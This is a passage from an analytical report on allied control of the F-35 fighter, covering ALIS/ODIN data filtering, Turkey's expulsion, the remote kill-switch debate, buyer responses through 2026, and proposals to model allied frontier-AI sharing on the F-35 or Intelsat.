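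Israel's operational need is a better explanation. Israel expected to fight at short notice, often without American forces and with its own bases under fire. Lockheed Martin accepted this argument, and one of its executives, Jack Crisler, told Defense News in 2016 that Israel would have "sovereign sustainability requirements". The Falklands War gave Britain a similar argument, but it had ended more than twenty years before Britain's negotiations, and British forces expected to fight mostly alongside American ones.

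Britain and Israel also asked for different things. Britain's 2006 demand for upgrades "without recourse to others" would have required access to the core source code. Israel had sought the code too, but it settled for permission to install its own systems alongside the American ones. Washington could grant this without exposing the code or changing the version everyone else flew, especially since Israel would pay for the extra work and test the results on its own aircraft.

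Israel's need and its position outside the partnership therefore probably mattered most, with its narrower request making it easier for Washington to agree. It is less clear whether Britain could have had the same arrangement. Its budget for national requirements might have covered one, but its public demands were about control of the whole jet rather than room to add a British system.

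## 2015 to 2026: control of the data that aircraft send to the United States

Israel was the only country to win the right to fly its F-35s without ALIS, the American logistics system. All the other air forces depended on ALIS, which continuously sent information about their aircraft to Lockheed Martin in Texas. Partners had raised concerns about this since 2013. By 2019 several had a tool that let them inspect and block outgoing data, although Lockheed Martin had built the tool and owned the computer that received the data.

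### From the jet to Fort Worth

In a March 2020 review of ALIS, GAO traced the route the data takes. The pilot loads the mission plan from a portable memory device called the "brick", which also stores mission and maintenance data during the flight. After landing, ground staff put the brick in a reader and copy the maintenance data, including codes that describe the jet's health, to the squadron's server.

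That server exchanges data with a national node called the Central Point of Entry. Most countries have one, and it also distributes software and data to all their squadrons. The node connects to the Autonomic Logistics Operating Unit, a single central computer that Lockheed Martin owns and that handles data from every F-35 in the world. The squadron, national and central levels all have separate servers for classified and unclassified data.

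Accounts differ on whether the jet also transmits this data in flight. In 2016 FlightGlobal reported that each jet had to send information to the hub in Fort Worth during and after every flight. The Register (2016) reported that the program had dropped a planned real-time link over "security concerns" and that crews downloaded the data after each flight. GAO's description fits The Register's account better.

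| Information | What it is for | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Part records and orders | replacing worn parts, stocking spares | how hard a country is flying its jets and which shortages would ground them |
| Fault and health codes | diagnosing failures, finding defects common to the fleet | how many jets are fit to fight |
| Aircraft location and availability | sending parts to the right base | deployments and preparations for war |
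| Pilot names, training and flight records | scheduling training | who the pilots are and how many are qualified |
| Mission recordings | debriefing, updating threat data | routes, tactics, communications and the radars the jet detected |

Even routine data can be revealing in bulk. If a country that normally orders ten tires a month suddenly ordered forty, someone watching the orders in Texas could guess that it was flying much more than usual, perhaps before its government said anything publicly.

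Mission recordings are the most sensitive data. The War Zone's *Foreign F-35 Users Spend Millions To Stop Jet's Computer From Sharing Their Secrets* warns that they could include "a host of national security secrets", though it is unclear how much of this data ever left a partner's territory.

Partners had reasons to worry even if they trusted the United States. Some had privacy laws that protected their pilots' records. Hackers might also steal the data from Lockheed Martin or one of its many subcontractors, and The War Zone points out that testing in 2017 found known but unfixed weaknesses in F-35 networks.

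### The threats disclosed in 2019

In June 2019 Defense News reported on Pentagon documents it had obtained that were marked "for official use only". Military Times carried the same report under the title *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't* (2019). According to the report, at least two countries had threatened either to leave the program or to "stop sending any data to the U.S." because they feared that ALIS would show the American military and Lockheed Martin when and where their jets were flying.

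The documents do not name these countries. They trace the complaints to 2013, when Australia's defense ministry reviewed the security of ALIS data. Italy had also objected in public. In 2017 a member of its air force told FlightGlobal that Italy wanted to avoid "any unnecessary disclosure" and had taken its own steps to prevent it. Neither Australia nor Italy is known to have threatened to leave the program.

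Vice Admiral Mat Winter, who ran the program, denied that anyone was pulling out, saying, "No one ever said those words to me." He had held the job only since 2017, and a partner could have made the threat earlier or to another official, so his statement and the documents may both be accurate.

Washington had been slow to respond. The program office did not list the problem as a deficiency until December 2016, when its top civilian, Todd Mellon, ordered staff to put it in the most serious category. One document describes the American services as "ambivalent to this issue", which is understandable because ALIS only sent their data to a contractor in their own country.

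The threat to stop sending data was more believable than the threat to leave. A country that left would have had to find another fighter, while one that cut off its data could presumably do so quickly and keep its jets. It would then have faced extra inspections and slower deliveries of spare parts, and the United States would have lost information about part of the fleet. Because partners held data the United States wanted, they had leverage over ALIS that they had never had over the source code.

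The article suggests that the countries stayed because the Pentagon gave them a way to control their data. The timing fits, since the tool reached its first users a few months before the article appeared. However, the documents don't record why any country stayed, and some may never have seriously planned to leave.

### A filter at the national node

Some partners started with their own temporary fixes. Australia planned an interim product that other partners could also use, and Italy was working on hardware and software to keep sensitive data from reaching the United States.

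In October 2016, the program office planned to have Lockheed Martin study a permanent solution, a "sovereign data gateway". FlightGlobal reported that the software would sit at each country's Central Point of Entry, where it could inspect traffic in both directions and block, modify or delay sensitive data. Partners saw checks on incoming traffic as part of their defense against cyberattacks. The program office said most partners had to be able to inspect the data before they could approve ALIS for their national networks.

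The Pentagon ordered the tool, by then called Sovereign Data Management, in August 2018. GCAC News' *Contract* (2018), a reprint of the official notice, gives the price as $26.1 million, which also covered studies of ALIS's security. The American services paid 79 percent and the international partners 21 percent, or about $5.5 million. The notice contradicts The War Zone's report that the partners paid for all of it.

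The notice lists only the ability to "review and block messages", not to modify or delay them, so the finished tool may do less than the program office described in 2016. Partners could block pilots' names and the location and availability of aircraft, according to FlightGlobal's *Lockheed to build ALIS data transfer controls*. By June 2019, Winter said, Norway, Israel, Britain and Italy had the tool, and the program was sending it to users in Asia and the Pacific.

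With the crude early version, a country might have had to block a report of a fuel pump fault to protect the name of the pilot who reported it, if both were in the same message. The program planned a finer filter for 2020, in a release called ALIS 3.6, that would separate releasable from nonreleasable data within each message. It is unclear whether partners ever received it. When Defense News published its story, the program still listed the issue as a deficiency of the most serious kind, and Winter could not say when that would change.

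There does not seem to be a minimum amount of data that every partner has to send. Lockheed Martin told FlightGlobal that it would continue to receive all the data intended for it "except for items each sovereign partner decides not to share". But a country that withholds too much will get worse support, because Lockheed Martin and the program office use the data to judge when a jet needs maintenance and which parts it will need.

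Partners decide what passes through the filter, but Lockheed Martin wrote it. The War Zone describes the company as highly protective of ALIS's code, so a partner that wanted to check whether the filter caught everything would probably have to test it without seeing its code. The filter does not reduce partners' dependence on software updates and spare parts from the United States, which is a separate concern.

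### Is the pooled data worth having?

The American argument for pooling data is strongest for rare faults. If a defect appears once in every 10,000 flight hours, a country with 15 jets that each fly 200 hours a year would see it about once every three years, and would probably treat it as bad luck. A pooled fleet of 1,000 jets flying at the same rate would see it 20 times a year, often enough for engineers to notice a pattern and warn everyone. These figures are invented, but small air forces do have this problem, and they gain the most from other countries' data.

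Pooling data also helps with spare parts. GAO explained in June 2026 that F-35 users share most of their support, including a global stock of parts. The stock's managers need to know which parts each country is using. If Norway hides its consumption, forecasts of demand become less accurate for Denmark as well.

So far the program has made poor use of the data it collects. A 2024 evaluation by the program office found that the office had underestimated how many spare parts the fleet needed. Officials told GAO that maintainers waited until parts ran out before ordering more, although they had data they could have used to predict the best time to order.

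Much of the data was also wrong or missing. Under F-35 policy, ALIS must hold a complete electronic record for every tracked part before a jet can fly. In June 2018, 213 of 263 spare parts arrived at one American site without the required records. When records were wrong or missing, ALIS often signaled that healthy jets should not fly, and commanders had to decide whether to override it. Staff at one location estimated that they spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year manually tracking information that ALIS should have captured.

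ALIS did not let squadrons search for solutions that Lockheed Martin had already given to other squadrons, so a squadron with a problem sent the company a request and waited, sometimes for months. At one site, unresolved requests about ALIS, mostly over part records, grounded jets for 9 percent of their possible flying hours in a year.

These examples all come from American squadrons, and they mostly show bad management and bad software. They don't show that pooling is a bad idea, but they weaken the case for asking partners to give up sensitive information, because the partners bear the risk right away and much of the promised benefit has yet to appear.

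The two sides' interests also conflict less than the dispute suggests. To predict when a pump will fail, an engineer needs to know how long it has run and what faults it has shown. The pilot's name is irrelevant, and the location of the base usually matters only for delivery or for problems such as corrosion. A good filter could remove such details with little harm to anyone, so partners were right to insist on one. The United States has a much stronger case for receiving data on faults and wear.

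Data on flying hours and availability are harder to withhold, because they are useful for ordering parts but also reveal what an air force is doing. Sending them late would help in some cases, since information about slow wear is nearly as useful after a month, but an urgent order for parts can't wait. A country at war might therefore have to choose between running short of spares and showing the United States how quickly it was using up its jets.

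### From ALIS to ODIN

The Pentagon has been replacing ALIS with ODIN since January 2020. A few months earlier, ALIS had about 4,700 open deficiencies, and the program office, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin were each working on a different redesign. The program office wanted a system it could change without depending on a single contractor.

Defense Daily reports that the program delivered the first 14 ODIN kits to squadrons between July 2021 and January 2022, replacing the oldest unclassified ALIS servers. But the new kits were still running ALIS software when DOT&E reviewed the transition in February 2024. ODIN is supposed to use cloud computing and smaller, self-contained applications, so that programmers can update one without disturbing the rest.

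The transition from ALIS to ODIN was still unfinished in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35 jet* (2026) describes a $47.6 million order for Lockheed Martin to develop, install and support hardware for the transition, so the program still depends on the company. In its review of fiscal 2025, DOT&E still described ALIS as the system that tracks maintenance and ODIN as its replacement. GAO reported that in April 2026 the Pentagon had finally shown that it was measuring how well ODIN worked and how it affected the fleet. In its status notes, GAO describes the name change as complete in one place and still to come in another, which suggests that the line between the two systems has blurred.

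DOT&E wanted the program to fix known cyber weaknesses in ALIS before moving its software to ODIN. Testers had planned nine cybersecurity tests across the F-35 program for fiscal 2025 but completed three, mainly because the test team had lost staff. The program office has said its own tests of ALIS and ODIN were successful, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report*.

ODIN probably changes little about who controls a partner's data. DOT&E reports that ODIN keeps the same squadron, country and enterprise levels as ALIS. A country can still filter what it sends at its national node, and a central level remains above that node. Neither DOT&E nor GAO describes any new rights for partners. More frequent updates could even make the filter harder to maintain, because someone might have to check after each change to the messages that the filter still catches what it should.

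### Sending classified data to allied command systems

Partners also want to feed what their jets detect into their own command networks. Lockheed Martin has shown this is possible with the Open Systems Gateway, a product that connects the F-35 to other systems.

Britain tried it first. Lockheed Martin (2024) announced that an F-35 flying from Fort Worth had sent classified data through the gateway and over commercial satellites to a Royal Air Force laboratory in Farnborough, England. There the data entered Nexus, a British command and control system. Air Commodore Chris Melville, who headed the British side of the project, called the trial "a key step forward", according to Jennings's report for Janes.

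The Dutch test was closer to combat. During the Ramstein Flag exercise in spring 2025, Dutch F-35s found several simulated ground targets and passed their details through the gateway to Keystone, a Dutch command system. Keystone sent the data to a rocket artillery unit, which hit a target on the ground, according to Lockheed Martin (2025). This was the first such exchange outside the United States. The Aviationist's *F-35 Executes First Live Classified Lightning II Data Share Outside the U.S* (2025) calls it the first with any non-American command system, but the British trial came earlier. Denmark has since held a similar demonstration.

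Nothing in these accounts suggests that Britain or the Netherlands needed the F-35's source code. Their systems only had to accept the data the gateway delivered, much as Israel's added software could work alongside the American programs without exposing them. Washington could therefore let allies use some of the jet's most valuable information in their own networks while withholding the code.

These were demonstrations, and they don't show that either country can use the connection every day. Most of the public information about them comes from Lockheed Martin, which sells the gateway. The company also controls the gateway's design, so an ally that wanted to send a new type of data through it would probably have to ask Lockheed Martin to add it.

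## 2019 to 2026: Turkey's removal and the fear of a remote shutdown

In 2019, Turkey became the only partner the United States has ever expelled from the F-35 program. Turkey had agreed to contribute $175 million toward development and planned to buy 100 F-35As, and its factories made parts for all the partners' jets. On July 12, it received the first components of the S-400, a Russian air-defense system. Five days later, the United States announced that it was removing Turkey from the program.

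### The security argument

An S-400 battery uses radar to find and track aircraft and to guide missiles at them. Stealth shortens the distance at which radar can detect a jet, by an amount that depends on the radar's frequency and its angle to the aircraft. A Turkish battery near a Turkish F-35 base could have tracked the same jets taking off and landing every day. Its operators would have known each jet's position and heading, so they could have recorded how it appeared on radar from every side.

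American officials feared that this information would reach Moscow, according to ABC News' *Trump says Turkey has agreed to remove Russian defense systems* (2026). For instance, Russian technicians servicing the system might have collected it. The White House said in 2019 that the F-35 "cannot coexist with a Russian intelligence collection platform".

Russia might have gained little. It already had S-400s in Syria, where Israeli F-35s flew nearby, and F-35s usually carry reflectors in peacetime that make them look bigger on radar. Turkey proposed a joint technical group to study the risk, but Washington did not accept. Still, a Russian crew in Syria saw the jets only occasionally and had to guess their course, while a Turkish crew could have compared its radar picture with the flight plan. The fear was reasonable, though nobody outside government can say how large the loss would have been.

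Turkey's purchase of Russian air defenses also makes the 2009 decision to withhold the source code look wiser. If Washington had given the code to all eight partners that year, Turkey would already have had it when it made the purchase within the next ten years. The United States could keep Turkey's jets and send its pilots home, but it could not have recovered code that Turkish engineers had already copied.

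### How Washington removed a partner

In April 2019 the United States stopped delivering F-35 equipment to Turkey. In June the acting defense secretary, Patrick Shanahan, gave Turkey until July 31 to drop the Russian purchase. The executive branch decided to remove Turkey, and Congress then made the decision hard to reverse. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2020 restricted transfers of F-35 aircraft, technology and support equipment to Turkey except under certain conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service. In December 2020 the State Department also imposed sanctions on Turkey's arms procurement agency under CAATSA, a 2017 law that penalizes major purchases from Russia's arms industry. The following year the remaining partners adopted a new production memorandum that left Turkey out.

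Turkish officials argued that the old memorandum did not let one state expel another. This argument did not help them, because the jets and the main assembly line were in the United States.

Turkey had formally accepted six aircraft, and its pilots were training on some of them at Luke Air Force Base in Arizona. None of the six went to Turkey. Congress later authorized the US Air Force to use the six, and in 2020 the Air Force bought eight more that Lockheed Martin was building for Turkey. President Recep Tayyip Erdogan says Turkey had invested $1.4 billion. This is eight times its development contribution, so most of the money presumably went toward aircraft and production.

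Replacing Turkey's suppliers was harder than withholding its jets. Turkish companies made roughly 1,000 different parts, and one company, Ayesaş, was the only source of the main cockpit display. Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said in July 2019 that moving the work would cost $500 million to $600 million, and that Turkey would lose more than $9 billion in expected orders. Congress directed savings from elsewhere in the F-35 program toward new parts suppliers and toward converting the Turkish jets for American use.

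Lord hoped to finish by March 2020, but the Pentagon let contractors keep buying Turkish parts under existing contracts into 2022. Turkish factories were therefore still supplying the program up to three years after Turkey's removal. Making parts gave Turkish companies some protection, but it did not give the Turkish government enough leverage to stay, since even $600 million is only about the price of seven or eight F-35As.

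### Turkey's position in December 2026

On December 1, 2026, President Trump said that Turkey had agreed to "get rid of the 400" and added, "We're going to get Turkey the F-35s." *Trump says Turkey agreed to get rid of Russian S-400 defenses* (Holland and Pamuk, 2026) reports that removing the S-400s would allow Washington to sell the jets legally.

Turkey still has to give up its S-400 missiles. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Trump could decide on the F-35s once the missiles had gone to another country, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye*. Neither he nor Trump named the country. Satam (2026) notes in *Turkey Could Rejoin F-35 Program After Agreeing to Give Up S-400s* that some reports pointed to the United Arab Emirates, which also wants the F-35. Greece's defense minister said his Saudi counterpart had denied that Saudi Arabia would take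 the missiles. The options under discussion include a transfer with Russia's consent, according to the Greek news site Enikos' *Τουρκικά ΜΜΕ για F-35* (2026).

Enikos adds that the administration must formally certify that Turkey no longer has the systems before it can overcome the restrictions in the defense authorization law and the CAATSA sanctions. Members of Congress from both parties have opposed any deal that would let Turkey keep the systems.

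Even then, Turkey might not recover what it lost. Trump spoke of selling it jets, which would make it a customer rather than a partner. Turkey's defense minister, Yaşar Güler, wants the country to rejoin the program and receive the original 100 aircraft on the original contract terms. Rejoining as a partner would presumably require the other members to agree, and the companies that took over Turkish parts contracts would be reluctant to give them back.

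### Is there a kill switch?

The United States could keep Turkey's jets by not delivering them. Other countries have their jets at home, and in 2025 some people in those countries began to ask whether the United States could disable them remotely.

The term "kill switch" spread that March, when the Trump administration suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week. Trump was also demanding Greenland from Denmark and saying that Canada should become an American state. Joachim Schranzhofer, a spokesman for the German sensor maker Hensoldt, told the newspaper Bild that the switch was more than a rumor, but that Washington could ground the jets more easily through their mission planning system. Hensoldt supplies radars for the rival Eurofighter, so it had a commercial interest in doubts about the F-35.

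The Joint Program Office replied, "There is no kill switch." Lockheed Martin said it gave every customer the infrastructure and data needed to sustain the aircraft. General Frederik Vansina, Belgium's chief of defense, said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft, and the Swiss defense ministry said nobody could block its jets from outside.

All of these people had reasons to reassure the public, and the governments were also defending their own purchases. None of those governments is known to have the full source code, so they could not have checked all of it for a hidden command. Their denials mostly show that they had found no switch and trusted American assurances.

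A claim that a switch exists needs evidence, such as a signal that the jet accepts, the code that acts on it, or an occasion when a jet stopped working on command. Nobody has published any of these. A switch would also endanger the United States, because American jets run closely related software and an enemy who discovered the command might be able to use it against them. Its discovery would probably end F-35 exports as well. A built-in switch is therefore unlikely, though it can't be ruled out.

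A software update might be a more practical way to disable a jet, because Washington could use it to remove a function or introduce a fault without having built anything in beforehand. A country could protect itself by refusing updates during a dispute, but its jets would then be running older software.

Marinero (2026), in *The F-35's Software Dependencies*, argues that American-managed systems give Washington operational control without needing a literal switch. His main comparison is with Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite network. In October 2026 Ukrainian forces reported that their terminals had stopped working properly above roughly 160 kilometers an hour, which disrupted their fast drones. Elon Musk said that the American military, and ultimately the president, decided on any such limits. Reports differed on whether the White House, the Pentagon or Musk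 had imposed this limit.

That episode shows that an outside authority can restrict equipment without touching it, but Starshield is a network service that the terminals need all the time. An F-35 carries its own software and can take off without an outside signal. Starshield is therefore a closer comparison for hosted services than for the F-35. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) applies the phrase "kill switch" to European worries after a brief shutoff of leading American AI models.

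### What Washington could withhold instead

The United States could still make a country's F-35s much less useful by refusing to support them. It has never publicly cut off a country that was flying the jet, so estimates of how quickly this would take effect have to draw on tests, the pace of ordinary work and older aircraft.

A shortage of spare parts would probably limit flying first. Suppose a country has 30 jets and 13 of them can fly, about the current American rate. If each month 5 percent of the working jets broke down in ways that local stocks could not fix, about ten would still fly after six months. At 20 percent a month, only three would. These breakdown rates are invented, but they show why an estimate of how long the fleet could keep flying has to range from weeks to many months. Mechanics could slow the decline by taking parts from grounded jets.

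The United States stopped supplying parts for Iran's F-14s after the 1979 revolution, yet Iran flew them throughout its war with Iraq and kept some in service for decades. It stripped parts from some aircraft, smuggled others in and made some locally. The F-35 would be harder to keep flying this way because it has far more software and its stealth coatings need special materials to maintain.

Two European countries have faced pressure to withhold F-35 parts from another user. In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court ordered the government to stop exporting them to Israel. That September Britain suspended about 30 arms export licenses for Israel but exempted parts going into the shared F-35 pool. Ministers said they could not exclude Israel without disrupting the whole fleet. Israel kept flying its F-35s. Washington would find it easier to exclude a single country because its program office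 oversees the pool and can decide where parts go.

If updates to the **mission data** stopped, the jets could still fly, and pilots could still recognize the threats listed in the files already on board. Those files might stay useful for many months in peacetime, but in a war an enemy could change its radar signals within days, and the jets might no longer identify them. Even the partners with their own laboratories would be vulnerable, since those laboratories are on an American base in Florida. During the 2025 suspension of aid to Ukraine, press reports said that the United States had also stopped updating the jammers on Ukrainian F-16s. If true, this would be the nearest known precedent.

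Losing core software updates would take longer to matter. American squadrons have kept flying while waiting years for upgrades, so other countries could do the same. They would go without new weapons and fixes for known faults, and after several years their jets would become harder to use alongside American ones.

Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defense, said in February 2026 that even without American updates, the F-35 would still be better than other fighters. He also suggested that owners could "jailbreak" it like an iPhone, meaning they could bypass its protections and install their own software. Nobody has shown publicly that this is possible. Even if it is, Dutch engineers would have to write and test software for a jet whose source code they don't have.

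Weapons could run out much sooner. Most of the missiles and bombs that fit in the F-35 are American, and a country in a major war might use up a small stock within weeks. Britain has some protection because its jets can carry the British-made ASRAAM and Paveway IV.

| What the United States withholds | When flying would suffer | When combat use would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to logistics servers | probably after more than two weeks | uncertain, since planning tools may degrade earlier |
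| Spare parts | weeks to many months | at the same pace as flying |
| Mission data | no direct effect | days to weeks if an enemy changes its signals, otherwise months |
| Core software updates | probably years | years, or sooner if a known fault needs repair |
| American weapons | no direct effect | when stocks run out, perhaps weeks into a major war |

The first row is based on the two-week American offline test in 2023. The other rows are rough judgments. A country facing several of these measures at once would be in trouble sooner than any single row suggests.

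The critics are right that Washington can exert pressure without a switch. But most of these measures would leave a country able to fight for at least a few days or weeks, whereas a true off switch would stop its jets when it most needed them.

### Shortages without a dispute

The F-35's support falls short even for the United States, which runs the program. The American *mission capable rate*, the share of time when jets can perform at least one of their missions, was down to 44 percent by fiscal 2025. The *full mission capable rate*, the share of time when they can perform all of their missions, fell from 38 percent in fiscal 2021 to 25 percent in fiscal 2025.

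According to Defense News, Air Force officials attributed part of the latest drop to new jets that could not perform their missions because their software was late. They also blamed scarce parts and corrosion.

The program office launched a recovery plan in June 2025, with 2030 targets of an 80 percent mission capable rate and a 65 percent fully mission capable rate. It estimates that keeping the fleet going will take $13.7 billion more than planned through fiscal 2031. About $2.2 billion of that pays for the recovery plan, and the other $11.5 billion covers the gap between what the services had budgeted and what the aircraft need. Officials told GAO that readiness would probably get worse before it got better.

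The October 2026 framework with Lockheed Martin should help a little. Satam reports that it includes initial spare parts and modification kits and is meant to let suppliers invest in capacity. But it also keeps production at its current pace, and each new jet will need support.

GAO's figures describe the American fleet and don't show how many Danish or Dutch jets can fly. They still matter to the kill switch debate because parts shortages would make political pressure hard to detect. If the United States wanted to punish Denmark, it could move Danish orders down the queue and blame the shortage. Danish officers might suspect the real reason but struggle to prove it. An ally might also mistake an ordinary delay for a threat.

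### The report that Britain had not seen

Outsiders have also lost one of their best sources on the program. GAO published the readiness figures in June 2026, but the Pentagon blocked a separate GAO report on F-35 production and upgrades, dated June 25. Bloomberg's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (2026) reports that GAO had reviewed the program every year since Congress required it to in 2005. Defense officials decided that the new edition contained Controlled Unclassified Information, a label for unclassified material with restricted distribution, and only the report's title is public.

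Congress's four defense committees still received the report, but Britain, the largest foreign contributor to the jet's development, apparently did not. In September Ben Obese-Jecty, a Conservative member of Parliament, asked whether the defence ministry had been given access. Luke Pollard, the defence minister, answered that it "has not had sight of" the 2026 edition, according to *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026).

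Pollard's answer concerned only this document, and Britain has staff in the program office, who may see much of the same data. But GAO's reports gave partners an independent check on what the program office and Lockheed Martin told them. The 2025 edition found that the company had delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all late, by an average of 238 days. A partner deciding when to retire its older fighters would want to know whether that had improved.

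The Pentagon has not publicly explained what was sensitive in the report. It may have had a real security concern, such as details of upgrades that an enemy could exploit, but GAO had published an edition every year for two decades. The findings may instead have been embarrassing. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without reading the report.

### How buyers responded

Nineteen countries have ordered the F-35, and the kill switch dispute has not led any of them to cancel outright. Several governments reconsidered their plans, but mostly for other reasons.

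**Spain** had never ordered the F-35, though its navy needs a replacement for its vertical-landing Harriers. In August 2025 the defense ministry said it was no longer considering the jet and would choose between the Eurofighter and FCAS, a fighter planned with France and Germany. Spain had just committed billions of euros in extra defense spending and wanted most of it to go to European companies, so industrial policy explains the decision better than software does. FCAS collapsed in 2026, which made the choice more awkward, and Defense News reported in June that Germany's options now included buying more F-35s. Neither European aircraft could have replaced the Harrier on Spain's existing ship, since neither can land vertically.

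**Switzerland** is cutting its order because of price. *Switzerland Is Cutting Back on Its Lockheed Martin F-35A Joint Strike Fighter* (Larson, 2026) reports that the country agreed to buy 36 jets for about 6.035 billion francs and now expects about 30. Keeping all 36 would cost another 1.1 billion francs. In September 2026 parliament approved 394 million more over the left's objections, according to La Télé's *Le Parlement approuve 394 millions supplémentaires pour les F-35* (2026). The budget per aircraft therefore rises from about 168 million francs to 214 million, though the budget also covers more than the jets.

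Swiss officials had told voters that the price was fixed, but a parliamentary committee found that no fixed-price agreement existed. Swissinfo's *F-35 jets* (2026) reports that the finding caused controversy but that no immediate changes would follow. Customers who buy through Foreign Military Sales normally pay what the equipment ends up costing the US government. Depending on that system has been expensive for Switzerland, even though nobody in Washington was trying to coerce the Swiss.

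**Canada** has not decided whether to buy all 88 jets it agreed to buy in January 2023. Prime Minister Mark Carney ordered a review of the purchase in March 2025, and Canada is firmly committed to only 16. Buckby (2026), in *Canada Signed an Agreement to Buy 88 Lockheed Martin F-35A Fighter Jets*, found no deadline for a decision. In late October 2026, days after the first two jets arrived, Defence Minister David McGuinty confirmed that the review was continuing, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase* (2026).

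Politics has clearly influenced the Canadian review. In August McGuinty acknowledged that the review was a "point of debate or dialog" while the two governments negotiated over trade (Trinh, 2026, *F-35 review part of 'extremely complex' negotiation as trade talks continues*). By November he was telling Reuters that he wanted to keep continental defense separate from tariffs, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Following report Pete Hegseth wants curbs, Canada says US defense ties intact*. Ottawa gains some bargaining power by leaving the purchase of 72 jets undecided, whatever it thinks of the aircraft.

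Price and jobs matter too. Buckby notes that Canada's procurement chief, a former fighter pilot, has called the F-35 unaffordable. Sweden's Saab is offering the Gripen E and would build it in Canada with several of the country's top aerospace firms (Pugliese 2026, *If Canada picks the Gripen fighter, these local firms would help Saab*). The Gripen would reduce Canada's dependence on the United States but not end it, because its engine is an American design subject to American export controls.

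For now, Canada has little protection against the treatment Turkey received. It accepted its first two jets at Luke Air Force Base, where Turkish pilots trained on aircraft they never took home. The Canadian Press' *Canada receives its first F-35 jets from U.S* (2026) reports that the air force could not immediately say when it would start training pilots on them. Nothing suggests that Washington plans to keep the jets, but it could do so without a kill switch while they are on an American base.

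**The Netherlands** has stayed with the F-35. In 2024 it decided to buy six more, for a planned fleet of 58, and it had not cut that number by early 2026, when Tuinman made his remark about jailbreaking. He was defending the aircraft as a good choice despite its dependence on the United States. The Dutch have already retired their F-16s from combat service, so if they gave up the F-35, they would have no other fighter while they waited for a replacement.

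Denmark had the best reason to leave. In March 2025 Rasmus Jarlov, chair of the Danish parliament's defense committee, said he regretted his part in choosing the F-35. He could imagine the United States demanding Greenland and threatening to disable Danish weapons if Denmark refused. Yet that October the government decided to buy 16 more, which would raise its fleet to 43. It has since finalized the order, according to Aviation Week's *Denmark Finalizes 2nd F-35 Order Despite Production Fire, Trump Threats*.

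Denmark already depended on American support for its first 27 jets, so buying more added fairly little to that dependence. A second type of fighter would have needed its own pilots, mechanics and spare parts. Denmark also wanted more aircraft quickly because of Russia, and the government may have hoped the purchase would improve relations with Washington.

In September 2026, two Danish F-35s deployed to Greenland for the first time, alongside American F-16s and Canadian CF-18s, as part of a NATO operation (Satam, 2026, *Denmark Deploys F-35s to Greenland for the First Time*). Two months later, the Danish parliament unanimously ratified a security agreement with the United States over the island, hoping to end the standoff (Jacobsen and Little, 2026, *Denmark ratifies Trump deal over Greenland, hoping to end conflict*). If the agreement holds, Denmark will not have to test how long its F-35s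 could fly without American help.

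## 2024 to 2026: proposals for allies to share a frontier AI system

At least one researcher has proposed the F-35 program as a model for sharing AI. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge suggested that the United States and its allies jointly build *frontier AI*, the most capable models of the day. Belfield finished the paper in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025. The argument starts from the cost of data centers, which would reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the largest training runs by 2030 if runs kept growing at their historical rate. That would be a huge gamble for even the richest companies.

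People often call this kind of project a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. Belfield thinks the comparison fails because CERN's research has few military uses, so rival states can safely take part. Frontier AI has many military uses, and a spy could steal it. The Joint Strike Fighter program seemed a closer match because allies shared the cost, the United States led it, and a private company did the work.

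Belfield's account of the F-35 has some problems, though. It puts the cost of initial research and development at $400 billion, but GAO's 2003 estimate was $33.1 billion, and the larger figure probably includes buying the aircraft. It also says that a partner's tier reflected how much technology it received. The tier actually set how a state could use the data it had, while American disclosure officials decided separately what to release. An ally that paid for a high tier in an AI project could likewise wrongly assume that its payment guaranteed access. The list of partners also omits Italy and Turkey, and Turkey's expulsion is probably the episode that an ally joining an AI project would most need to know about.

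### What allies would get from an American-led partnership

In Belfield's partnership, the US government would notify and consult its allies, but they would have no vote on its decisions. Belfield considered consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by contribution, but thought each could cause gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. Allies would have to rely on complaining or leaving, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice" and "exit". The data centers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them.

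The project would grow in five phases:

1. The states agree on funding and place advance orders for the next generation of AI chips, because other buyers would already have taken the current one.
2. They build a data center and train one frontier model as a pilot.
3. If the pilot works, they pay for larger training runs, deciding on each new generation every year or two.
4. Private and national projects join, because chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first.
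5. The partnership negotiates monitoring agreements with adversaries.

Belfield describes two ways to give allies access to the finished model. The partnership could keep the weights and let allied users send requests through an *API*, an interface that lets one program use another over a network. Or it could send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each allied country, which could adapt the model and offer it to local users. Inspectors would check that nobody copied the weights or trained the model to do something dangerous, much as nuclear inspectors check that power stations do not divert uranium.

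Belfield leaves open whether an ally would get only an API or the weights. An ally with only an API would have less than an F-35 partner, while one with the weights would have more than the United States is known to have given any F-35 partner, because it could modify the system itself.

The United States would have reasons to include allies. They could share the cost, and they have Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese chip factories, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity in places such as Scandinavia. They could also threaten to pool these resources in a rival project. Belfield doubts they would carry out this threat, because the East Asian allies depend on American protection against China.

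The right to leave would be worth little to an ally that had already paid, because the chips and data centers would stay in the United States. But Belfield's phases give the ally some leverage, since Washington would have to ask for more money with each new generation.

### Votes for allies, or a project without the United States

Forethought, a research organization, wants allies to have votes as well. Its model is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own and run a worldwide satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5 percent, so it needed some European support for those. Members also had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, whereas F-35 partners never had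 such access to the aircraft's technology.

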